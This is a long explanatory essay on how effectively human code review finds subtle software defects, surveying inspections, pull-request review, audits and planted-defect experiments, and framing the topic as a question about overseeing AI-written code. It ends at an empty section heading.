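# How well human code review finds subtle defects in large software

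## What code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, people other than the author read a program's source code to find what is wrong with it. Some teams do this before they adopt a piece of code, others years afterwards. Google requires review for every change to its main body of code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 25,000 developers there were making over 20,000 changes each working day.

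Reviewers want several things from code review. The early Google employee who introduced it there mainly wanted code that other developers could understand, and was glad if reviewers also found bugs. But people also rely on review as a safeguard against defects, which are errors in the code that can make the program behave wrongly. Its success as a safeguard depends on how many defects reviewers find, and which ones.

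The same question arises in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some people hold that if an AI system produced something harmful, the people inspecting its work would notice and correct it. That depends on how much inspection catches, which researchers have measured for code in experiments and project records going back some fifty years. Researchers disagree about the value of reviewing code that AI systems write. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, regard review as the main point of control over the code's quality. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, a position paper without new data, argues that human review of such code gives no real assurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks correct and passes its tests.

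### Inspections, pull requests and audits

According to Kamalı and colleagues, a programmer who was stuck in the first decades of computing might show a colleague a printout, but hardly anyone reviewed code routinely. Michael Fagan, an IBM manager who had moved from hardware to software in 1971, developed the first systematic method. While working on hardware, he had teams of engineers study each design before production, because an error that reached the silicon meant scrapping the parts. They found many defects that testing had missed. He then tried this on programs. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls colleagues ridiculing the idea and telling him to get on with his job. After three and a half years of trials, he published the method in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976).

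A Fagan inspection is a procedure with assigned roles. Fagan recommended a team of four: the designer of the program, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the inspection. Each member first studies the material alone. Then the team meets, and one member, the reader, talks through the program in his own words until the team has covered every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When somebody spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reader goes on. Nobody discusses how to fix it, because Fagan thought a team worked best with only one objective at a time. The coder makes the repairs later and the moderator checks them. If the repairs change more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

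Fagan's inspections are slow. He limited a session to two hours because he had seen teams find fewer errors after that, and he gave 150 lines of code an hour as a cautious pace for systems software. At that pace, a thousand lines take nearly seven hours of meetings, or four sessions, plus each member's preparation time. In return, the inspectors have a lot of information to work with. They get a complete unit of the program, its specifications, and a checklist that colleagues compiled from errors found in earlier inspections, and they can question the people who designed and wrote the code.

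By the 1990s researchers had begun to doubt that the meeting was worth holding. Fagan had written that people find far fewer errors while preparing than in the meeting, but Kamalı and colleagues summarise a study by the researcher Lawrence Votta which found that most defects turned up during preparation. Open-source projects such as Linux could not hold meetings because their contributors were scattered around the world. Their developers posted changes to a mailing list, and whoever had the time and knowledge replied.

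Most review today follows that pattern, with better tools. A developer submits a proposed set of changes to a program, called a pull request, for review before the project merges it into the main code. The website GitHub made pull requests popular after its launch in 2008. The reviewer mainly sees a "diff", which shows the lines the author has added and removed, with a little of the code around them. GitHub's guide *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to go through the changes one file at a time and mark each file as viewed, which collapses it. Reviewers can comment on single lines, and at the end they approve the changes or request more. A request for changes prevents merging only if the project has set a rule to that effect.

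Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes reviewed in Google's own code review tool from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and half of all reviews were finished in less than four hours, including waiting time. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on reviewing, which leaves well under an hour for each change. The tool shows the results of automated checks next to the diff. It doesn't show the rest of the program unless the reviewer opens it, and the reviewer has to think of a reason to do so.

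An audit is a dedicated search for flaws in existing code, regardless of who wrote it or when. Outside specialists usually do the work, and they usually look for vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit. Auditors can read any file within the agreed scope, run the program and build tools to attack it. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 smart contract audits by the security company Trail of Bits. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain. The company allotted between one and twelve person-weeks to each audit, with a median of four. Its auditors used automated tools in all but two audits, but they found most flaws through manual analysis.

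A recent audit of OpenVPN, a widely used program for encrypted network connections, was much larger. Four people worked on it for 16 weeks and delivered their report in March 2026. Heuse explains in *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* that they first worked out with the developers how an attacker might try to harm the system, then used this to choose which functions to read closely, rather than reading the code from top to bottom. They also ran automated tests on parts of the program that nobody had tested that way, and had an AI system go over the code at the end. They found 18 issues, one of them critical, mostly by reading the code.

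### What makes a defect subtle

Many defects give themselves away. The program crashes the first time someone runs it, or a line is so odd that any reader stops at it. A subtle defect leaves the code looking normal and working in ordinary use. It shows only under rare inputs, or when someone reads distant parts of the program together. Suppose a club keeps its membership list with a program that contains this function, in the language Python:

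```python
def renewal_date(joined):
    """Membership runs for one year from the day of joining."""
    return date(joined.year + 1, joined.month, joined.day)
```

The function calculates a member's renewal date by adding one to the year they joined and keeping the month and day. Its name and comment match the code. Someone who joins on 3 May 2027 has to renew on 3 May 2028, and a test with that date, or almost any other, passes. But if someone joins on 29 February 2028, the function tries to create the date 29 February 2029, which does not exist, and Python stops with an error. The function fails on one day in each four-year cycle of 1,461 days.

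A reviewer could study those three lines for a long time without seeing the defect, because nothing in them is wrong by itself. The code conflicts with a fact about the calendar, which the reviewer has to know and think to apply. The defect looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, so it is easy to overestimate what a careful reader would have found unprompted.

The critical flaw in OpenVPN is a real case in which the missing fact is elsewhere in the software. To reject forged traffic, the server compares a number in each incoming packet with several acceptable values. The comparison function returns zero when two values match, and the language C treats zero as "false". The line that calls the function therefore looks as if it accepts a packet when the values match, but it accepts one when they differ. Because there is more than one acceptable value, at least one always differs from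 the number in the packet, so the check let every packet through. Legitimate users had no reason to notice, but an attacker could send forged packets until the server ran out of resources.

Fagan's 1976 checklist already included the question of whether code tests for ON where it should test for OFF. The inverted line had still been in OpenVPN since May 2022, so it was there when other auditors examined the program in 2023. Heuse leaves open whether their assignment included that part of the code, so they may not have read the line. But the case shows that such an error can remain in heavily used security software for almost four years.

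### Catch rates, false alarms and the unknown total

The natural measure of a safeguard against defects is its catch rate: the share of the defects present that a reviewer, or a whole review process, finds. Fagan defined it for inspections under the name "error detection efficiency":

$$\text{error detection efficiency} = \frac{\text{errors found by an inspection}}{\text{total errors in the product before inspection}} \times 100$$

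His worked example is a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurance company Aetna in 1975. Design and code inspections together found 38 errors. Testing found eight more, and six months of actual use revealed no others. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 known errors, or 82 percent.

The denominator of that fraction is a guess, because 46 is the number of errors found by then, not necessarily the number present. If ten more were undiscovered, the inspectors' rate was 38 out of 56, or 68 percent. The six months of use without a reported error are some reassurance, but a defect that appears only under rare conditions, such as on 29 February, could have gone unnoticed in that time.

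Fagan also used the formula in reverse, to estimate how many errors remained. He reasoned that if inspections catch 50 percent of errors and one inspection finds ten in a module, about ten remain. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires an established catch rate, and establishing that rate requires knowing the total number of errors.

In practice, people estimate the total number of defects by counting those found by some later date. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), which notes that the true number is difficult to measure, gathered catch rates published by companies and researchers. These ranged from 19 to 93 percent. Part of that spread must come from real differences between teams and programs, but part comes from how the total was counted. The 93 percent, from an IBM project in Britain, is a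 share of all the defects found over the life of the product. A figure of around 70 percent, from the computer maker Bull, is a share of those found by the end of system testing. The 19 percent, from Hewlett-Packard, covers only defects that testing could also have found. Briand and colleagues also expected their data to come from companies that had had some success with inspections, so the published rates probably overstate how well inspections usually work.

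Using known defects in place of the total makes the catch rate too high, because the denominator leaves out the defects that nobody has found. The rate is most inflated for subtle defects, since they are the most likely to be still undiscovered when the counting stops. An audit report is an extreme case because it has no denominator at all. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from a fund that arranges audits of open-source software, lists 24 published audits with 231 security-related findings, 16 of them critical or high in severity. That is a useful amount of repair work, but nobody can calculate a catch rate from the findings without knowing how many defects the auditors missed.

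Researchers disagree on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three definitions in the literature. Some researchers count only problems that make the program fail when it runs. Others count any incorrect code, whether or not it causes a failure. The broadest definition includes every quality problem, even a confusing name or a missing comment. A reviewer who reports twenty confusing names but misses one inverted check does well under the broadest definition and badly under the narrowest, so catch rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

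A high catch rate is also worth little if the reviewer achieves it by marking every line as suspect. Measuring a review's success therefore also requires counting false alarms, which are reported defects that turn out not to be defects. These are easier to count than missed defects because they are all on the reviewer's list, where somebody can check them. In a study of 130 inspection sessions that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, Siy and Votta classed 22 percent of the findings as false alarms. Each false alarm takes up the code author's time, and an author who has looked into several for nothing may give the next report less attention than it deserves.

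Researchers can work around the unknown total number of defects in several ways, each with limitations. In capture-recapture, several people review the same code independently, and the overlap between their findings is used to estimate how many defects they all missed. Researchers can also collect escaped defects, which passed review and were discovered later, and examine the reviews that missed them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared Chromium OS reviews that caught vulnerabilities with reviews that missed them. Researchers can also plant defects in a program and count how many the reviewers find. This gives an exact catch rate, but only for the kinds of defects that experimenters think to plant.

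## Experiments with planted defects: how many reviewers find

To measure an exact catch rate, experimenters have to know a program's defects in advance. Some invent the defects. Others record the mistakes the original programmer made and put them back into the finished program, which makes the defects more natural. Most of these experiments compare reading with testing, but they also show how many of the defects people find by each method.

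### Reading compared with testing

At IBM, Myers (1978) asked 59 experienced professionals to find the faults in a small program that breaks text into lines of limited length (*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*). *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes his method. The program had 63 statements and 15 faults. Sixteen people tested it without seeing the code, and sixteen tested it with the code in front of them. The other 27 reviewed the code in teams of three, first alone and then in a meeting of up to 90 minutes. The testers could continue until they believed they had found every fault. On average, people found about a third of the faults. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number they found, but the reviewers spent the most time per fault.

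Myers also saw enormous differences between individuals. Burke's blog post *The best ways to find bugs in your code* describes what seems to be the same experiment, in which the average was five bugs out of 15 and nobody found more than nine. Because the reviewers worked in teams, the experiment gives no catch rate for a single reader.

Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985) reports an experiment with 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote satellite support software and had ten years' experience on average. The four programs ran from 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults in total. Two of the programs contained only faults that their programmers had made during development, while the other two also contained planted faults.

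Each participant examined three programs, each on a different day and with a different method. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification, without seeing the code. In structural testing, they used the code to choose inputs that would run every statement at least once. In code reading by "stepwise abstraction", they wrote down what each of the smallest pieces of the program did, combined these descriptions until they had one for the whole program, and compared that with the specification.

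One of the programs shows why this takes effort. It keeps a list of up to five numbers, and this function, in the language FORTRAN, should return the length of the list:

```fortran
FUNCTION LSTLEN (LSTEND)
INTEGER LSTEND
LSTLEN = LSTEND - 1
RETURN
END
```

The variable LSTEND starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the program adds a number to a list that has room. It therefore already equals the list's length, and subtracting one makes the answer too small. The function looks sensible on its own because a programmer might well use such a variable to mark the place after the last item, and subtracting one would then be correct. A reader has to work out what LSTEND means from the other functions that maintain it.

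The professionals found 49.8 percent of the faults on average over the three methods. Reading beat the average of the two kinds of testing by 16.0 percentage points. Since every professional used each method once, the average for reading works out as

$$49.8 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 16.0 \approx 60 \text{ percent}$$

Over all 74 participants, the readers averaged 54 percent, which implies about 49 percent for the students.

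Across all methods, individual professionals found anywhere from none to all of the faults in a program, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some of that spread arose because some programs were harder than others. Years of experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with faults found, so experience accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The eight most senior professionals, who had worked for 15 years on average, found 5.0 faults per program, and the most junior group found 3.9.

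After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average, they estimated 75 percent but had found 50 percent. Code readers judged their own work better than testers did, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and their results. Still, reviewers in ordinary work have to decide for themselves when to stop, and those who overestimate how much they have found are likely to stop too early.

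In 1995 Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott published a replication with 50 students in two groups at the University of Kaiserslautern. According to Lott and Rombach, the experiment used three C programs of 260 to 282 lines, with 11 to 14 faults each, and a session took three to four hours. The readers now had to write their own description of the program before they saw the official specification. The students detected about half of the known defects on average, again with large differences between individuals. Readers and testers detected similar shares, and the students' experience did not correlate with their results.

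Repeated experiments have not settled whether reading code works better than testing it. Roper, Wood and Miller repeated the comparison with 47 more students in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, after other researchers had run versions of it at least four times over 20 years. In William Hetzel's 1976 experiment, which Lott and Rombach also cover, 39 students and professionals did worse by reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) ran their experiment eight times with students in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. Reading again did worse than testing, and its success varied strongly from program to program.

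Differences in reading method cannot fully explain the different rankings, although Basili and Selby point out that Hetzel and Myers had examined methods other than stepwise abstraction. Lott and Rombach describe Hetzel's readers as also building up a specification from the smallest pieces of code, and the students in the experiment by Juristo and colleagues used stepwise abstraction itself. The NASA professionals may have been better readers than most students. For someone who relies on review as a safeguard, the proportion of faults found matters more than the ranking. Even the professionals, using a demanding method on a few pages of code, missed about 40 percent of the faults.

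### Which faults the readers missed

A reader's chance of finding a given fault can differ from the 60 percent average. Over all methods, the professionals found about 75 percent of the faults in the list program, 47 percent in a text program and 28 percent in a program that maintains a database of references. The database program was more than twice as long as either of the others, but three programs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of the faults themselves. The faults in the list program were also unusually easy to find together. At least four of the seven come from the same confusion about LSTEND, so a reader who notices it once knows where else to look.

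Several of the 34 faults were subtle, including two that cause failures only on certain input. The text program fills its empty input buffer with the letter "z", so it ignores a valid line that begins with "z". The database program treats the key "ZZZ" as the end of its input, so it drops a genuine record with that key and every record after it.

Basili and Selby break their results down by fault type but don't give a separate catch rate for subtle faults. Readers had their clearest advantage on interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. They found a little under half of these, while each group of testers found less than a third. Readers found only about a fifth of the data faults, which involve incorrect use of a data structure, but this figure is rough because the programs contained only three such faults. One was a missing check on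 whether the database program's tables still had room. A missing check is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no line to look at.

People also overlooked errors that were easy to see. An error message in the text program reads "word to long", and fewer than one in five readers reported the misspelling, though some may have thought it too trivial to mention. The testers noticed only 70 percent of the failures their own tests produced, even though they had the wrong output in front of them. In Hetzel's experiment, people noticed about half. Reviewers may therefore miss some defects through inattention, even when they understand the code well.

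The text program was a version of the one Myers had used, but Basili and Selby left out some of the more controversial faults and counted nine where Myers had counted 15. Their professionals found 4.2 of the nine on average, or 47 percent, while Myers's participants found about five of the 15, or a third. The numbers of faults found are close, so much of the difference between the two catch rates comes from which faults the experimenters counted.

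### Security flaws

A reviewer looking for vulnerabilities has to imagine what an attacker might do, which specifications rarely describe. In 2013 Edmundson and colleagues tested how well web developers do this by hiring 30 of them to manually review a small web application. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) identify the application as Anchor CMS, a program for managing website content.

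The code had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, all long familiar to web developers. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a user's browser send a request the user did not intend. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the website executes part of it as a database command.

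None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. If each developer had had an 80 percent chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, about six of the 30 would have found all seven. Either the typical catch rate was well below 80 percent, or at least one vulnerability was much harder to find than the rest. Charoenwet and colleagues, summarising this and similar studies, conclude that developers can identify some security problems, such as cross-site scripting, but that their effectiveness is relatively low.

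Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, which agrees with the weak effect of experience in the NASA study. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between good and poor reviewers may lie in how readily they report a suspicion. A project that chose reviewers by catch rate alone might also select those who raise the most false alarms.

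Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the How and the Why*, studied longer programs with flaws that nobody had planted. In a three-week university course built around a secure-programming contest, 14 teams of students spent the first week writing software to control the devices in a home and enforce rules about what each user could do. The programs averaged 2,363 lines. Each team then received the other teams' code and earned points by demonstrating attacks on it, while repairing its own. Two researchers independently searched the programs for flaws and later checked their list against the attacks that the teams had submitted, so the list omits any flaw that both the researchers and the teams missed.

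The teams were good at finding simple programming mistakes, often while testing for something else. They also came across places where another team had failed to implement a security requirement, usually while looking for a related problem. But they rarely looked for flaws that arose because the programmers had misunderstood a security concept. Finding these took deeper knowledge and specially designed tests. Teams that found the same flaw had to share the points for it, which gave them a reason to look for these harder flaws, but they still preferred to search for simple ones. When an attack was impractical, teams could submit a written report that pointed to the insecure lines and explained the problem, but none did.

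The contest allowed testing as well as reading, so its results don't measure the catch rate for reading alone. They suggest that people search for the kinds of flaws they already know how to find. Reviewers who share the author's misunderstanding could read the code several times without getting closer to the flaw.

### The results together and the 60 percent figure

The table lists the results. Where the researchers give no separate average for reading, it shows the average over all methods.

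| Experiment | Reviewers | Code and time | Defects | Average found | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | 59 professionals, 27 of them reviewing in teams of three | One program of 63 statements; no time limit for testers, meetings of up to 90 minutes for reviewers | 15 general faults | About 33%, all methods | Very large; apparently nobody found more than nine |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 | Three programs of 147 to 365 lines; 2.75 hours each on average | 7 to 12 general faults per program | About 60% by reading; 50%, all methods | 0 to 100%, all methods |
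| Basili and Selby, students | 42 in two groups | Three programs per group, 145 to 365 lines; 3.3 and 4.7 hours each on average | 6 to 12 general faults per program | About 49% by reading; 55% and 40% in the two groups, all methods | 0 to 100% in the larger group, all methods |
| Kamsties and Lott | 50 students in two groups | Three programs of 260 to 282 lines; three to four hours each | 11 to 14 general faults per program | About 50%, all methods | Large |
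| Edmundson and colleagues | 30 hired web developers | One small web application | 7 vulnerabilities of three types | Less than the full set for every reviewer | Unrelated to experience |
| Fulton and colleagues | 14 student teams | Programs averaging 2,363 lines; about two weeks alongside repairs | Vulnerabilities that the teams had created themselves | Mostly simple mistakes and missing requirements | Flaws from misunderstandings rarely targeted |

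People who write about code review often say that it catches 60 percent of defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius open their paper with this figure and credit it to Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, who had also led the NASA experiment. The figure is the share of all defects in a piece of software ("product defects") caught by a review process in which several people may take part. It happens to match the average for the NASA professionals when they read code, but that experiment measured how many defects from a fixed list one person found.

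The share of defects that review finds depends on when the counting stops, as do the company rates of 19 to 93 percent that Briand and colleagues collected. Sixty percent is a plausible value from the middle of that range, but it isn't a constant. The share also depends on what counts as a defect. In the reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius examined themselves, three quarters of the findings had no effect on the software's visible behavior. If all such findings count as defects, a review process could catch 60 percent of them and still miss most of the faults that make a program fail.

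### What carries over to large software

The experimental rates are probably too high for subtle defects in large programs, although some conditions of the experiments made defects harder to find than they would be in ordinary review. The participants were reading strangers' code for the first time. The programs Basili and Selby used had no comments, which they call a worst case for readers, and participants could not ask the author what LSTEND meant. A reviewer at a company often knows the project already and can ask the author questions.

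In other respects the participants had an easier task. They had a specification of what the program should do, whereas a reviewer of a pull request may have only a short description of the change. They also knew the code had faults, and many developers who overlook a vulnerability do find it after an explicit warning. Faults were frequent too, with 34 in the 826 lines of the four NASA programs, or one in every 24. By comparison, the insurance program in Fagan's worked example had one known error in about 97 statements before inspection. People who expect frequent faults probably read more suspiciously than people who have just approved a long run of harmless changes.

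The short sessions are unlikely to explain most of the faults that participants missed. The professionals spent 2.75 hours on each program, or a little over 80 lines an hour, which is about half the speed that Fagan recommended for an inspection meeting. Over the whole experiment, participants who spent longer did not find more faults. This does not prove that more time is useless, because some of the slower participants may have needed it just to understand the code.

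The choice of faults also favours the reviewers. Experimenters who take natural faults from a program's history can use only those that somebody has already found, so they probably leave out the subtlest.

The largest difference is scale. The NASA participants could read an entire program in an afternoon. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues searched for flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They attacked the running system and used automated tools rather than trying to read all the code. Each of their four techniques found vulnerabilities that the others missed. Four graduate students spent a combined 11 months full-time and 20 months part-time collecting the data, with help from other students.

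At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, an inspection team would need about 26,600 hours of meetings to go through OpenMRS once, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for every member. Reviewers of a system that size therefore see it mostly in small pieces, as developers change it. If a defect arises from two pieces that different people wrote years apart, no reviewer may ever see both together. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers find a defect under those conditions.

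## Experiments on what makes a defect easy to miss

A reviewer can miss a defect by never looking at the code that reveals it, by looking at that code and suspecting nothing, or by suspecting a problem but failing to work out what the program will do. These failures need different remedies. Telling reviewers to watch for security flaws doesn't help if they never open the file that contains one, and those who do open it still need to understand the code.

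An overall catch rate does not distinguish between the three failures. Some researchers have partly separated them by changing one condition of a review, such as the kind of defect or the reviewers' instructions, while keeping the rest the same.

### When the evidence is in another file

Much modern software consists of classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. Classes constantly call one another's functions. Many of these functions are only a few lines long and look simple, but to understand one line, a reader may have to follow a chain of calls through several files. In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) ran three experiments with computer science students at the University of Strathclyde to study how this affects reviewers.

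In the first experiment, 41 students had up to two hours to read about 200 lines of Java code that added video reservations to a library's lending system. They had just programmed such a system, so they knew what it was for. They worked in two groups, each with its own set of ten defects, and read the code however they liked. On average they found about 65 percent of the defects.

For eleven defects, all the evidence was in the code under review. To find nine others, which Dunsmore calls delocalised, a reader also needed information from elsewhere, such as another class or the documentation of Java's standard library. The share of students who found a defect averaged 76 percent for the first group and 51 percent for the delocalised defects. Three of the delocalised defects were still easy to find, because two contradicted the diagram of the system and the students' own knowledge of libraries,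 and students could guess the third. At least half of the students missed each of the other six.

This loop, slightly simplified, contains one of the six. It should delete reservations whose date has passed:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < reservations.size(); i++) {
    if (today.after(reservations.elementAt(i))) {
        reservations.removeElementAt(i);
    }
}
```

The function `after` checks whether one date is later than another. Here the program gives it a whole reservation instead of the reservation's date. Java allows this because `after` accepts any kind of object. But `after` always returns false if the object isn't a date, so the loop never deletes anything. To see this, a reader has to know two facts that aren't in the loop, that the list holds reservations rather than dates and that `after` returns false for anything but a date. Nine of the 18 students who had this defect in their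 code found it.

Nobody in either group found a defect caused by deleting items from a list while stepping through it. The loop above would have the same problem if its comparison worked. After it deleted the third reservation, the fourth would move into third place, and the loop would go on to fourth place without checking the reservation that had moved.

Dunsmore recorded when students found each defect, and the times suggest that most students read the code from top to bottom. Some probably missed scattered defects because they never looked at the other files, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, Dunsmore asked students which documentation they had opened. For most defects, no more than a quarter of those who had opened the relevant documentation found the defect, though the others may have opened it for another reason.

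### Reading techniques for scattered evidence

Dunsmore designed a systematic technique that makes reviewers follow these trails. They start with the classes that depend least on others. For each function, they write a short description of what it does, looking up anything they need outside the function. This is close to the stepwise abstraction that the NASA professionals used, adapted to code that often refers to other files.

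Fifty-three students reviewed two additions to a hotel booking system, with 90 minutes for each review. Each student reviewed one addition without guidance and, two weeks later, the other with the systematic technique. In the code for booking a gym, unguided readers found an average of 3.4 of 13 defects and systematic readers found 3.9. In the code for booking conference rooms, the averages were 3.0 and 3.4 of 10. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and practice could also explain them because everyone used the technique second.

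The technique had more effect on which defects the students found. No unguided reader found any of three defects with scattered evidence, while between 12 and 32 percent of systematic readers found each one. But only 32 percent of systematic readers noticed a line that passed values to a function in the wrong order, compared with 75 percent of unguided readers. The systematic readers had already read that function, and Dunsmore suspects that the prescribed order discouraged them from going back to it.

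The technique may suit some people better than others. Of the nine students who had found the fewest defects without guidance, eight improved with it. This is partly to be expected, since people who score close to zero once usually do better the next time. But in the third experiment Dunsmore ranked students by their earlier programming marks, and the weaker ones again did slightly better with the technique than the stronger ones.

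In that experiment, 69 new students reviewed 200 lines of an airline booking system containing 14 defects. One group of 23 used a slightly revised version of the systematic technique. Another worked through a checklist of 18 questions, such as whether a function uses all the values it receives. The last group wrote down situations the program had to handle ("use cases"), such as a customer cancelling a booking too late, and traced what the code would do in each. The table gives the average catch rates. The rates for defects with local and scattered evidence are calculated from Dunsmore's figures for each defect.

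| Technique | Six defects with local evidence | Eight defects with scattered evidence | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 63% | 45% | 52% |
| Systematic | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Use cases | 46% | 37% | 41% |

The checklist group did best overall, although differences of this size would arise by chance about nine times in a hundred if the techniques were equally good. Its whole lead over the systematic group came from defects with local evidence. The two groups did equally well on scattered defects, which is disappointing for the systematic technique because it was designed to find them.

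The checklist's clearest success was with a function that ignored one of the values it received. In the checklist group, 83 percent reported this defect, compared with 26 percent of the systematic group and 22 percent of the use-case group. The other students had the same code, so most of them must have either read it without suspecting a defect or thought an unused value wasn't worth reporting. But the test favoured the checklist, because Dunsmore had derived its questions from the defects in the first two experiments, and 11 of the 14 new defects were similar to those. A checklist based on past defects should work less well on new kinds.

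Missing code remained hard to notice. Nobody in the systematic group saw that the program failed at one point to call a function it needed. Describing what each function does focuses a reviewer on the code that is there, and noticing an omission requires a separate account of what should be there. The use-case group had such an account, in diagrams that showed which calls the program should make, but only 30 percent of them found the missing call. Nobody in any group found a defect that depended on a subtle feature of Java's standard library.

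### Splitting a large change

A team can change what it asks reviewers to read instead of training them to read differently. Developers often put unrelated changes into one pull request, and many of their colleagues find such bundles hard to review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested whether splitting a bundle helps. The 28 participants, a mix of software developers and graduate students, first got to know a 3,000-line arcade game by programming three small additions to it. Then they reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files, with three planted defects. Half received the changes as one pull request, and the others received them as two, one with new behaviour for an enemy character and one that tidied up code shared by all the enemies.

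Splitting the change into two pull requests did not raise the catch rate. The 14 people with a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the 14 with two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 28 people found the third defect. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and 100 lines of combined changes may be too few to overwhelm a reviewer. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim in which students completed review tasks better when the changes were separate.

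Reviewers with split changes raised one false alarm, compared with six among the other reviewers. In one of the six, a reviewer complained that only a single class used a certain function, when related classes used it too. Scattered evidence can mislead reviewers into reporting defects that don't exist, as well as hide real ones. Reviewers with split changes searched more for context, which may have helped them avoid such mistakes. But the evidence is weak, because this is a single significant result based on seven false alarms, and the researchers compared several outcomes without adjusting their statistics for that.

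Reading order may matter too. In 2017, Baum and colleagues proposed a theory of the best order for reviewing the parts of a change. Di Biase and colleagues' experiment didn't test it, because everyone reviewed in GitHub's default order. Their paper does summarise a 2006 eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues, in which reviewers who spent too little time on a first read through the whole program took longer to find its defects. A later replication had the same result. A quick reader may reach the defective line before knowing enough about the rest of the program to recognise the defect.

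### Looking without suspecting

To study reviewers who look at a flaw and suspect nothing, an experimenter has to show them all the evidence. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues did this in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) with 146 people, most of whom worked in software. The participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. They knew the study was about code review, but not that it was about security. Each person was randomly given a version with one of two vulnerabilities, both of which involved using outside input without checking it.

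Eighty people had a version open to SQL injection. The code pasted an employee's ID directly into a database command, which is the standard textbook example. The other 66 had a flaw with no famous example. Employees could buy extra vacation days, and a function calculated the price:

$$\text{price} = \text{number of days} \times \text{rate for the employee's level} \times 10$$

An employee could enter a negative number of days. At a rate of 2, buying −5 days costs −100, so the company pays the employee. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, also came from a missing check on a number supplied from outside.

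After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and asked those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Negative number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the ordinary review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

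Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection in the ordinary review, but that figure is an odds ratio. The catch rate there was about three times as high.

The 20 people who found the flaw only after the warning evidently knew enough to recognise it. Many of them said they had been checking whether the code was correct and well written, and hadn't been thinking about security. No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw on a second look anyway. However, 70 people had missed an ordinary bug in the same code the first time, and none of them reported it the second time. Rereading alone seems to have helped little, although by then they were looking for something else.

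The follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem because each of its 150 participants reviewed the code only once. They reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. When the database reported an error, the program copied the whole failed command, including the user's private details, into a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

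The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and told the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also received a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, including some irrelevant to the code, as a general checklist would. The shorter one had seven, all chosen to fit this code.

| Instructions | People | Found the log problem | Found the MD5 problem |
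|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One instruction raised the share of reviewers who caught the MD5 flaw from 21 to 61 percent, and the share who caught the log flaw from one in 33 to almost half. None of Dunsmore's reading techniques had an effect that large. Everyone reviewed the same code, so most of the reviewers who didn't get the instruction and missed these flaws must have failed to suspect them.

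The effect may be smaller in everyday work. More than 500 people opened the experiment's web page and only 150 completed it properly, so the participants were probably more willing than average to follow instructions. Each participant did only one review, and a developer who sees the same reminder on every pull request may stop noticing it. The two vulnerabilities were also the only defects planted in the code, so Braz and colleagues could not measure whether people who concentrated on security missed other kinds of bugs more often.

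### Suspecting without working it out

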